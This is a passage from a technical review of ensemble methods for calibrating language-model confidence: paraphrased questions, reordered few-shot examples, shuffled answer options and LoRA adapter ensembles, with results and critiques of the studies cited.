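Yang and colleagues did report ECE, on small models from 2023: Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. They tried four kinds of rewording on multiple-choice science questions:

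- *Reword* replaces words with synonyms.
- *Rephrase* also changes the sentence structure.
- *Paraphrase* rebuilds the question, often substantially.
- *Expansion* adds detail or context.

They reworded only the question, not the options, although the order of the options can also affect the answer. Each model answered ten versions of each question, always choosing the most probable next token. The most common answer was the prediction, and the fraction of the ten answers that matched it was the confidence.

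The main baseline gives every answer 100% confidence, so its ECE equals its error rate, and almost any measure of uncertainty would beat it. The comparison with the model's token probabilities on the original question is more informative. The table averages this comparison over the nine combinations of three models and three datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
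| Token probabilities, original question | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Share of ten reworded questions | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The Brier score here adds up the errors over all answer options, so it can reach 2. Rewording halved ECE and improved AUROC, but it lowered accuracy by almost ten points and made the Brier score slightly worse. The comparison is biased in favour of rewording, because Yang and colleagues chose the kind of rewording, out of four, that had the best Brier score for each combination on the same results.

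Repeated sampling of the original question worked much less well for Mistral. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, its accuracy was 0.746 and its ECE was 0.272, so it was wrong on about a quarter of the questions but almost fully confident on all of them. Adding *rephrase* versions cut ECE to 0.106 and improved the Brier score from 0.511 to 0.485, though accuracy fell to 0.640. For the two Llama 2 models, repeated sampling already produced usefully varied answers. Across three datasets, the best kind of rewording had a better Brier score than plain resampling in only one of the six cases for these models.

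Yang and colleagues explain the effect with a model of a two-option question. Let $d$ be the logit of option A minus the logit of the other option, so the language model gives A a probability of $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$. Rewording the question adds noise $\epsilon$ to this margin, and the language model answers A whenever $d+\epsilon>0$. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1, this happens with probability $\sigma(d)$. The fraction of A answers over many rewordings therefore approximates the token probability, which a text-only interface doesn't show.

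That alone would not help with a tuned model, because its token probabilities are overconfident. But if the noise has a scale $s$ greater than 1, the share of A answers becomes $\sigma(d/s)$. This is the same as temperature scaling, which softens the probabilities by dividing the logits by one fitted number. With $s=2$, a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.81. Temperature scaling could do the same with a single call per question, given labelled data and access to the logits.

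Softening the probabilities equally on every question does not change how the answers rank by confidence, though, so it cannot improve AUROC. In Yang and colleagues' results, AUROC rose in all nine combinations. Rewording probably disturbed the model more on questions it got wrong, and temperature scaling cannot supply that information. Some of the rise may instead come from the change in the answers, since the reworded questions produced more errors.

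### Robots and vision-language models

Zollo and Zemel applied prompt ensembles to models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The robot always acts on the original instruction, and the 20 paraphrases are used only to estimate its chance of success. The confidence for each paraphrase is the average probability of the tokens that encode the first movement, and the final score is the mean of the 20 confidences. Each row below covers 500 simulated trials.

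| Model | Task suite | ECE, original instruction | ECE, 20 paraphrases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | −40% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | −40% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | −24% |
| NORA | Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | −7% |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | −3% |
| MolmoAct | Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | +1% |

The gain is large for one model and close to zero for the other three. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of its trials, so at most 3 of its 16 points of ECE can come from overconfidence, and the rest come from underconfidence. The Brier score improved far less than ECE, by 3% to 4% for OpenVLA. Zollo and Zemel also tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 paraphrases, and the error generally fell as they added more. Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose 10 because it was the smallest number at which the gains had nearly levelled off. Yang and colleagues got their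 best Brier score with about 5 paraphrases, because accuracy kept falling as they added more.

Zollo and Zemel's robot score averages the model's confidence in the first movement it plans under each wording, so it is the members' average confidence and not the confidence of a linear pool. The movement planned under a new wording exactly matched the original in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the task suite, although the differences were mostly small. Such disagreement between members does not lower the score. Averaging can only cancel noise in the individual confidence values, or lower the score because the model is less sure of unfamiliar wordings.

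Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a similar score on five models that answer questions about images, three of them from 2025. Each model answered the original question and ten paraphrases written by GPT-5-mini, and the confidence was the average of the eleven answers' token-based confidences. Over about 30,500 test questions per model, this gave an average ECE of 0.185 and an AUROC of 0.60. P(True) did worse, with an ECE of 0.380 and an AUROC of 0.557. Asking the models to state their confidence gave a worse ECE of 0.275 but a better AUROC of 0.656.

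The score was worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones for the newer models. AUROC was 0.735 for DeepSeek-VL2 and 0.685 for LLaVA-NeXT, but 0.618 for Gemma 3, 0.529 for Qwen3-VL and 0.434 for InternVL3.5, where the score ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. This is a weak test of paraphrasing. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not compare the answers across wordings, so a model that confidently answers "cat" to six wordings and "dog" to five gets a high score. They also did not report the score for the original wording alone, and they used the ensemble as a baseline for their own method.

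### Learning a weight for each prompt

Some prompts work better than others, and a few labelled examples can show which. In 2024 Tonolini and colleagues proposed Bayesian prompt ensembles, which learn a weight for each prompt. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, who used the method to classify texts with Mistral 7B, write the combined prediction as

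$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,p(y\mid x,\theta_i),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i}w_i=1$$

where $\theta_i$ is prompt $i$. This is a linear pool with unequal weights. The objective for choosing the weights combines the likelihood of the labelled examples with the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal. In the usual variational form, with no prompt preferred in advance, one maximises

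$$J(w)=\sum_{i}w_iL_i-\sum_{i}w_i\log w_i,\qquad L_i=\sum_{j}\log p(y_j\mid x_j,\theta_i)$$

Here $L_i$ is the total log probability that prompt $i$ gave to the correct labels $y_j$. The first term moves weight towards prompts that predicted the labels well, and the second spreads it out. The maximum is at

$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i}}{\sum_k e^{L_k}}$$

which is the Bayesian posterior probability of each prompt.

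As the number of labelled examples grows, this solution puts nearly all the weight on one prompt. If two prompts have average log losses of 0.60 and 0.65, $L$ differs by 1 after 20 examples, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. After 200 examples, $L$ differs by 10, and the better prompt has more than 99.99% of the weight. The method then effectively uses only that prompt, even if a mixture would have a lower log loss.

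Learning a weight for each prompt also requires using the same prompts on every question. That suits classification, where the instruction stays fixed and only the text changes. New paraphrases for each question have no earlier results from which to estimate individual weights, so one could at most learn a weight for each type of rewording.

### Altered questions and stable errors

Paraphrases sometimes change the question. One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the correct option is saliva in the mouth. The expanded version mentions "enzyme secretion", which points towards two wrong options that begin with "Enzymes". In the sample they gave the rewriting model to imitate, a question about which skin surface produces the most heat became one about which part of the skin does. Yang and colleagues suspect some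 rewordings destroyed the meaning completely, which would explain why accuracy fell as they added more rewordings.

Some of the disagreement between such paraphrases is therefore justified, because they are different questions. It still lowers the average confidence and can lower ECE, but the answers also get worse. One remedy, used in the robot experiments, is to keep the answer to the original question and use the paraphrases only to measure confidence, as the share of them that produce the same answer. Accuracy then doesn't change, but voting can no longer correct a mistake in the original answer.

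Averaging over paraphrases can't correct a wrong belief that the model holds under every wording, because all the members share the error. Such beliefs may partly explain why the Llama 2 chat model's AUROC on TriviaQA was still 0.045 below the base model's after paraphrasing. When Huang and colleagues resampled tuned models on the original question, the same confident errors kept recurring. Paraphrasing the question might have changed some of these answers, but not those where the model had learned the wrong fact.

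## Averaging over worked examples, their order and the answer options

In few-shot prompting, the user puts several solved examples, or demonstrations, before the question. The model continues the pattern with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The choice of examples, their order and the order of any answer options all affect the prediction without changing the right answer, so an ensemble can vary any of them as well as the wording of the question.

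Suppose a prompt contains two positive and two negative film reviews, followed by a new review to label. Based on the new review alone, the logit of "positive" would be 0.4 higher than that of "negative". The model also has a recency bias, which adds 1 to the logit of the last label it read. If the last example is positive, the difference is 1.4 and the probability of "positive" is 0.80. If it is negative, the difference is −0.6 and the probability is 0.35. Reordering the same four examples can therefore change the answer. The linear pool of the two probabilities is 0.58, close to the 0.60 that the review alone would give.

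As with paraphrases, tuning that multiplied these logits by five would push the probabilities for the two orders further apart, to 0.999 and 0.05, and their average would be 0.52.

### How large order effects are

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones. They tested 14 open-weight models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 Nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. For each task they drew 10 sets of examples, put every set into the same 10 random orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions for each of the 100 combinations. The prompts held 8 to 28 examples.

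Reordering the same examples changed accuracy with an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for replacing the examples while keeping the order fixed. Replacing the examples had a 9% larger effect than reordering them on classification tasks, and a 46% larger effect on maths problems with written-out answers.

These averages cover a wide range. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders was 8.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B on DBPedia, which asks for one of 14 categories, and 0.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU. For GPT-5 Nano, the order of the examples mattered slightly more than which examples were selected. Differences in accuracy also understate how much individual answers change, because a model can get different questions wrong under two orders and still have the same accuracy. The study did not measure how often answers changed between orders, or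 calibration.

With labelled questions, one can look for a good order instead of averaging over many. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight, and about 250 labelled questions were enough to choose among them. For Llama 3.1 8B on DBPedia, the chosen order had 64% accuracy and the average order 33%, so an ensemble over random orders would contain many poor members. The orders that worked best on GSM8K did not transfer to MATH, a set of harder problems, where they scored 14.5% against 14.8% for random orders.

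### Averaging over orders

Permutation averaging needs no labels beyond those in the prompt. It takes $k$ labelled examples and draws a few random orders from the $k!$ possible ones (40,320 for eight examples). Each order gives one prompt, ending with the same test input, and the label probabilities from all the prompts are combined with the linear pool. If a label is several tokens long, such as "card_declined", its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each renormalised over the tokens that could continue a valid label.

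*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) tested this with five orders on Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model. The eight tasks included choosing tools, detecting toxic text, recognising what a customer wants and answering medical exam questions. The researchers picked the examples either at random or by similarity to the test input.

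Dhar and colleagues compared it with two methods that can work in a single pass, because a model reading a prompt also predicts each example's label from the examples before it. Comparing these predictions with the true labels in the prompt shows how overconfident the model is on the task. One method fits a temperature to these predictions and applies it to the test question. The other, CalibFormer, is a separate network with 0.61 million parameters, trained on three other language models and ten other tasks. It reads the model's top two probabilities at each example and how well the model did on the previous one, then estimates the chance that the final answer is right. Both methods need an extra call per example if the interface doesn't return probabilities for the prompt's own tokens.

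| Method | ECE, random examples | ECE, similar examples | Brier score, random | Brier score, similar | Accuracy, random (%) | Accuracy, similar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.257 | 0.183 | 0.646 | 0.476 | 59.0 | 69.8 |
| Average of five orders | 0.214 | 0.141 | 0.612 | 0.439 | 59.8 | 70.7 |
| Temperature fitted in the prompt | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.575 | 0.437 | 59.0 | 69.8 |
| CalibFormer | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.560 | 0.422 | 59.0 | 69.8 |

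Averaging removed about a sixth of ECE with random examples and under a quarter with similar ones. Accuracy rose by less than a point, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. Temperature scaling removed far more ECE with fewer passes. Averaging compared better on the Brier score. With similar examples, it matched temperature scaling overall and beat CalibFormer on three of the eight tasks.

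Dhar and colleagues ran permutation averaging only on this model, because it took a lot of compute and had shown no gains in small pilots. The averages in the table may therefore make permutation averaging look better than it is.

### Changing the examples and the template

Reordering keeps the same examples in every prompt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, also changed the examples, the template (the fixed wording around each input), or both. Their main model was Flan-T5 Large, an instruction-tuned model with 783 million parameters, and each prompt contained three examples.

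They merged the members' predictions in three ways. The mean is the linear pool. The maximum rule takes the highest probability that any member gave each label, then rescales these values to sum to one. Majority voting finds the answer with the most total probability among the members that chose it, then averages those members and ignores the rest. Applied to the three hypothetical ensembles from the discussion of pooling, where A is right 70% of the time, the rules give A these probabilities:

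| Ensemble | Members' probabilities for A | Mean | Maximum | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Wide | 0.95, 0.70, 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Split | 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

Majority voting ignores disagreement that should lower confidence. The maximum rule lowers confidence even in the ensemble whose members make similar predictions, because it scores the losing label by the highest probability any member gave it.

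The experiments followed the same pattern. This table shows the ECE of few-shot prompting, averaged over four tasks: natural language inference, five-way film sentiment (SST-5), party manifesto topics, and hate speech. A single prompt had an ECE of 0.320.

| What varies | Mean | Maximum | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.314 | 0.276 | 0.319 |
| Template | 0.284 | 0.234 | 0.325 |
| Both | 0.281 | 0.195 | 0.331 |

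Linear pooling over different examples barely reduced ECE, and changing the template helped more. Varying both and using the maximum rule reduced ECE the most but made predictions worse. Macro F1 (an average over labels that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 37.6 to 33.8 on SST-5 and from 13.0 to 11.2 on the manifestos. Results were better when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on prompts containing examples. On hate speech, the same combination then cut ECE from 0.251 to 0.115 while macro F1 rose from 58.7 to 60.1.

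Much of the maximum rule's success probably comes simply from lowering confidence. Adding a member to the ensemble can raise a label's maximum probability but never lower it, and the leading label, already near one, has less room to rise than the others. Confidence therefore tends to fall as the ensemble grows, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues report that ensembling cut ECE by 43% on average, but this compares the single prompt with the best variant, which they chose using the same results. Temperature scaling reached an ECE of 0.07 to 0.08 on the three tasks where they tried it with few-shot prompts, lower than the best ensembles. When they fitted the temperature on labelled data with unbalanced classes, ECE on the manifestos rose to 0.933 for all four ways of using the model, so the fit had probably failed completely. Some other ECE values in the paper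 cannot be right, such as 0.907 for a model with 95% accuracy and a log loss of 0.15, so the comparison between merging rules is more reliable than the absolute levels.

### Shuffling the answer options

Multiple-choice questions have another arbitrary feature, which is the letter attached to each option. Consider "What is the capital of Australia?" with four options. Suppose the model's logits for Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth would be 1.0, 0.6, 0 and 0, but whichever option comes first, as A, gets an extra 1.0. Rotating the list gives every option each letter once:

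| Order of options, A to D | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Sydney, Melbourne, Perth, Canberra | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Melbourne, Perth, Canberra, Sydney | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Perth, Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
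| Without position bias | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

One has to translate letters back into options before averaging, because A stands for a different city in each row. Four of the 24 possible orders, the rotations, are enough to put each option under each letter once. But Sydney still comes straight after Canberra in three of the four, so random orders are the better choice if neighbouring options influence each other.

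Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called CAPE in *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*. It creates ensemble members by permuting the answer options and paraphrasing the prompt template, with no extra training. They reported better calibration for instruction-tuned models. The two changes complement each other, because paraphrasing the template exposes a dependence on wording that shuffling the options would not.

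### Splitting the options into groups

Long lists of options cause more trouble than the order of the options. In *Self-Ensemble*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same science questions with increasing numbers of wrong options. Average accuracy fell from 89.9% with two options to 66.8% with eight. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since every added option is another way to be wrong.

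Their method splits the options at random into groups, asks the question once per group with only that group's options, and records each option's probability within its group. It then repeats this with new random splits and averages each option's probabilities. For the eight-option questions they used 20 splits into two groups of four. Two given options land in the same group in three splits out of seven on average, so the right answer appears with each wrong option about nine times.

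A naive implementation would take 40 passes. Xu and colleagues need only one, because they write the question once and put all the groups after it in a single sequence. An attention mask lets each token use only the earlier tokens in the question and its own group. The position numbers restart after the question for every group, so each group is processed as if it came directly after the question. The output at the end of each group gives that group's probabilities. Both changes are necessary. On the eight-option questions, LLaMA-3-8B scored 80.7% with both, 67.4% without the new position numbers and 19.2% without the mask. The method requires control over the model's internals, which a commercial interface does not offer.

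| Model | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, vector scaling (%) | Accuracy, Self-Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 62.4 | 64.9 | 68.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 50.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.0 | 63.0 | 68.1 |

These figures are averages over three datasets. Vector scaling, the comparison method, fits a scale and an offset for each option letter on labelled data. Xu and colleagues did not test shuffling the full list, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from shorter lists and how much from averaging over positions.

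The evidence on confidence is weaker. Xu and colleagues plotted how often confidence exceeded each threshold and found that it rose on right answers and fell on wrong ones, but they reported no ECE. The averages also need rescaling before they can serve as confidences, because they can add up to more than one. For example, if the right answer and the strongest wrong answer each get 0.9 when they are in different groups, and 0.8 and 0.15 when they are in the same group, their averages are 0.86 and 0.58.

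### Which errors cancel

Let $s(y)$ be the logit that the model would give answer $y$ from the content of the question, and let $b_m(y)$ be what the layout of prompt $m$ adds. The logits of the logarithmic pool are, up to a constant,

$$s(y)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}b_m(y)$$

If the layouts are balanced, the second term is the same for every answer and cancels out. In the Australian example, each city comes first once in four rotations, so each gains 0.25 and the logarithmic pool gives Canberra exactly 0.42. The linear pool gives a value close to 0.42.

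Rotating the options balances a preference for a letter or a place in the list, and reordering the examples balances recency bias. Reordering cannot correct an excess of one label, because a prompt with three positive reviews out of four still has three in any order. Correcting the excess requires example sets with different mixes of labels or equal numbers of each label. None of these changes removes a preference for a label word itself, such as "positive" over "negative", since the word appears in every prompt. Other methods estimate this bias and subtract it from the logits, but that can make results worse. When Dhar and colleagues did so with random examples on Phi-4-mini-instruct, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.2% and ECE rose from 0.257 to 0.278.

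This averaging does not change $s(y)$. If the model's logits were 1.0 for Sydney and 0.6 for Canberra, averaging over the same four rotations would give Sydney a probability of 0.40, and the model would choose the wrong answer more consistently than before.

Dhar and colleagues' results for separate tasks fit this account. With random examples, averaging over orders reduced ECE from 0.212 to 0.153 for sorting requests into 60 intents, and accuracy rose from 58.5% to 60.2%. On medical exam questions, ECE fell only from 0.218 to 0.212, and accuracy stayed at about 52.5%. Worked examples can show a model how intent labels are used, but a few unrelated exam questions teach it little medicine, whatever their order. The medical questions kept their options in the original order throughout, so some of the remaining error may be position bias.

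## Ensembles of low-rank adapters on one shared model

Rewording a question or shuffling its options does not change false information stored in the model's weights, but ensemble members with different weights could give substantively different answers. Full copies of a large model are awkward to store and load, because even one copy of LLaMA-13b, a base model from 2023, takes up 25 GB. Adapters avoid this problem because the members share the original weights and differ only in a small correction to them.

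### The correction and its size

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices. Let $W$ be one of them, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all $dk$ entries. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\alpha BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

The rank $r$ is small, often 8, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Training changes only $B$ and $A$, which have $r(d+k)$ entries in total. In LLaMA-13b, the matrices that compute attention queries and values are 5,120 by 5,120, so each has 26.2 million entries, while a rank-8 correction has 81,920. Adapting both matrices in all 40 layers takes 6.6 million parameters, about 0.05% of the model. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) report in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* that such an adapter takes up 30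 MB and loads onto a GPU in 0.1 seconds, compared with about six seconds for the full model.

Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and all members begin as the same model. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, and $\eta$ the step size. Under plain gradient descent, the first step changes only $B$, and the correction becomes

$$\alpha BA=-\eta\alpha^2\,G A^{\top}A$$

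Full fine-tuning would move $W$ by $-\eta G$. The factor $A^{\top}A$ keeps only the part of that move in the $r$ directions spanned by the rows of $A$. Two members with different random $A$ therefore change $W$ differently even if they are trained on the same data.

### Five adapters on one base model

To build an ensemble of $K$ adapters, one runs the fine-tuning $K$ times, each time with a fresh random $A$ and a new shuffle of the training data, and saves the pair of matrices from each run. At test time the base model stays in memory, each adapter gives its own probabilities, and the linear pool combines them. Storage hardly grows with $K$, but computation grows in proportion to it, because each adapter changes the activations from the first layer onwards and so needs its own pass through the whole model.

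Wang and colleagues proposed this method and tested it on LLaMA-13b with six sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained five adapters per set for 20 epochs, minimising the log loss of the correct option. These are the results of the five-adapter ensembles without extra regularization:

| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
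| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1.46 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 2.72 |
| MMLU STEM | 411 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 4.04 |

ECE is low where there are thousands of training questions and very high where there are about 400. Assigning a probability of 25% to each of four options gives a log loss of 1.39, and the ensemble did worse than that on the last three datasets. On MMLU STEM, the ensemble was right 41% of the time, and its average confidence was about 81% if all its calibration errors were overconfidence. The five adapters each go through the same 400 questions 20 times, so they probably all overfit and share much of this error.

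Across the datasets and training methods, averaging five adapters still usually gave higher accuracy and lower ECE than using one. Adding more adapters continued to help up to 20, but each addition helped less.

Regularization, which limits how far training can take the model from its starting point, did more about the extreme errors. Wang and colleagues tried three forms of it:

- A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned and pretrained models' predictions.
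- Early stopping after one to three epochs.
- Very strong weight decay on $B$, which shrinks its entries towards zero at each step.

The usual weight decay of 0.01 had almost no effect on overconfidence, so they raised it to between 100 and 1,000. With their step size, the top setting shrinks $B$ by 5% per step. Regularization usually improved ECE, though it often reduced accuracy. On the MMLU subsets, log loss rose steeply during training with or without ensembling, and weight decay prevented the rise. Combining ensembling with weight decay gave the best log loss.

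Regularization and ensembling can also work against each other. With a strong divergence penalty or very early stopping, the gain from ensembling could vanish because all five adapters stayed close to the pretrained model and therefore to one another. This problem was smallest with weight decay.

On CommonsenseQA, Wang and colleagues varied each of the two sources of variety while fixing the other. Either alone was enough to make an ensemble work, and shuffling the data contributed more than changing the random $A$. They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off units at test time so that a single adapter gives several predictions, but the gains were marginal. Retraining only the last layer five times gave ensembles that were too weak, with 52% accuracy on CommonsenseQA against 83% for adapters.

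### A Bayesian reading

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, interpret the average over adapters as approximate Bayesian inference. Their prior says that the right weights $\theta$ follow a normal distribution around the pretrained ones, with variance $1/\lambda$. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn this into a posterior, and the ideal prediction averages over it:

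$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid x,\theta_k)$$

Each adapter represents one narrow spike in the posterior. The prior adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\lVert B^{(i)}A^{(i)}\rVert^2$ to each member's training loss, where $i$ runs over the adapted matrices. The penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights, which Wang and colleagues used because it worked, can therefore be interpreted as a belief that those weights are roughly right.

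Five equally weighted adapters only crudely approximate a posterior distribution over millions of parameters, and separate training runs are not guaranteed to reach each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A prior centred on the pretrained model also starts from that model's errors.

### Learning one adapter with random weights

Instead of training five adapters, one can train a single adapter and learn how much its weights may vary. In the simplest version, each entry of $A$ has a learned mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and every use of the model draws a new value $m+s\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. Training maximises

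$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid A,B)\bigr]-D(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is the prior. The first term rewards draws that predict the training answers, and the second penalises $q$ for departing from the prior, which stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. At test time one draws several adapters from $q$ and takes the linear pool of their predictions.

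Suppose the mean adapter gives option A a logit 3 higher than option B's on a two-option question, so A's probability is 0.95. If this difference has a standard deviation of 3 across random draws of the adapter, the average probability is about 0.81. On a question with the same mean difference where the draws agree closely, it stays near 0.95. Temperature scaling would divide the logits by the same temperature on both questions.

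*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) describes several ways to obtain the distribution. Laplace-LoRA trains an ordinary adapter, then fits a normal distribution around it, using the curvature of the loss to set the width. SWAG-LoRA fits a normal distribution to the weights visited during training. BLoB learns the means and variances during fine-tuning and needs about 1.5 times as many trainable parameters as LoRA.

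Two methods from 2026 make far fewer values random. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the matrices $A$ and $B$ a small random matrix $U$, 9 by 9 in the main experiments. A normalizing flow, which is an invertible neural network, reshapes the distribution of $U$ so that it need not be normal, and learned matrices expand a draw of $U$ to the full size of $A$ or $B$. The method adds 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million.

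The sparse method of Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, rests on the fact that $BA$ is a sum of $r$ components, each the product of one column $b_j$ of $B$ and one row $a_j$ of $A$. Their DALorRA switches components on and off at random:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{j=1}^{r}z_j\,b_ja_j,\qquad z_j\in\{0,1\}$$

Training learns the probability that each $z_j$ is 1. This requires one number per component, 520 in total for Llama 3.1 8B. The components themselves are fixed once training ends.

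### Calibration against ordinary ensembles

Both papers used the same six tasks: two sizes of WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to), two sets of school science questions, OpenBookQA, and BoolQ (yes/no questions). The table gives ECE averaged over the six.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
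| Single adapter | 0.180 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Checkpoints from one training run | 0.152 | – | – |
| Separately trained adapters | – | 0.177 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | – | – |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.048 | 0.254 | 0.055 |
| BLoB | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.050 | – | – |
| DALorRA | – | 0.043 | 0.041 |

Separately trained adapters removed only 10% of ECE on Llama 2 and 19% on Llama 3.1. They also raised accuracy by about one percentage point. If the models were overconfident throughout, that gain accounts for roughly half of the drop in ECE, so their confidence barely fell. Lin and colleagues compared their method only with a weaker ensemble, made of checkpoints saved during one run. On the harder science questions, that ensemble's ECE was 0.261, the same as the single adapter's.

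The learned distributions left much less error, but the ranking among them is uncertain. Lin and colleagues report ECE reductions of up to 84%, but that figure comes from the small WinoGrande set. Over all six tasks the reduction is 72%, and the older Laplace method does slightly better. Their training also used label smoothing, which can lower ECE by itself, so it would account for some of the gain if the baselines trained without it. On the small WinoGrande set, Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of 0.049 but a log loss of 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each answer a probability of 0.5, so a few wrong answers probably still had probabilities near one.

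The two papers report very different results for Laplace-LoRA on Llama 2. On ARC-Easy, Lin and colleagues report an ECE of 0.034, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.459. Accuracy was 85%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.15 of the second figure, and the rest must come from underconfidence. The fitted distribution behind that figure was far too wide. Comparisons between methods therefore depend heavily on who ran the baselines.

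Why do random draws around one adapter beat several adapters trained separately? I would not credit diversity, and neither does the evidence.

Each member of an ordinary ensemble minimizes only log loss and can overfit as badly as a single adapter. A learned distribution is trained to predict well under random changes to its weights, and the penalty term keeps it near the prior. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing every random switch in DALorRA with its average value, so that each answer takes one pass. Calibration stayed competitive, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the training rather than the averaging. A stronger baseline for both methods would be an ensemble of heavily regularized adapters, which gave Wang and colleagues their best log loss.

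Separate adapters helped more on unfamiliar questions. Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 on OpenBookQA and tested it on college chemistry and physics, with about 100 questions in each subject. Average ECE was 0.37 for one adapter, 0.23 for the ensemble and 0.15 for DALorRA. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on four other subject areas. ECE was 0.36 for one adapter, 0.31 for the checkpoint ensemble, 0.18 for temperature scaling and 0.15 for Bayesian-LoRA. All of these models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on average, so an error of 0.15 is still large.

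### Time and memory

The next table gives costs as multiples of those for one ordinary adapter.

| Method | Predictions averaged | Training time | Peak memory | Inference time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained adapters | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Lin and colleagues |
| Laplace-LoRA | – | 1.12 | 1.00 | 4.36 | Lin and colleagues |
| BLoB | 4 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 | Lin and colleagues |
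| Bayesian-LoRA | 2 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.52 | Lin and colleagues |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 2.79 | Lin and colleagues |
| BLoB | 10 | 1.06 | 1.07–1.14 | 10.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DALorRA | 10 | 0.60–0.72 | 1.19–1.21 | 6.2–7.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

The memory figure for separate adapters assumes that they train at the same time, each with its own copy of the base model. Training them one after another needs only the memory of a single run. The newer methods therefore mainly save training time, since every method that averages predictions still has to compute those predictions for each question.

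DALorRA trains surprisingly fast. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, but during training the switches take values between 0 and 1, so the model still computes every component. A difference in implementation seems equally likely to explain the speed.

### The price of a shared history

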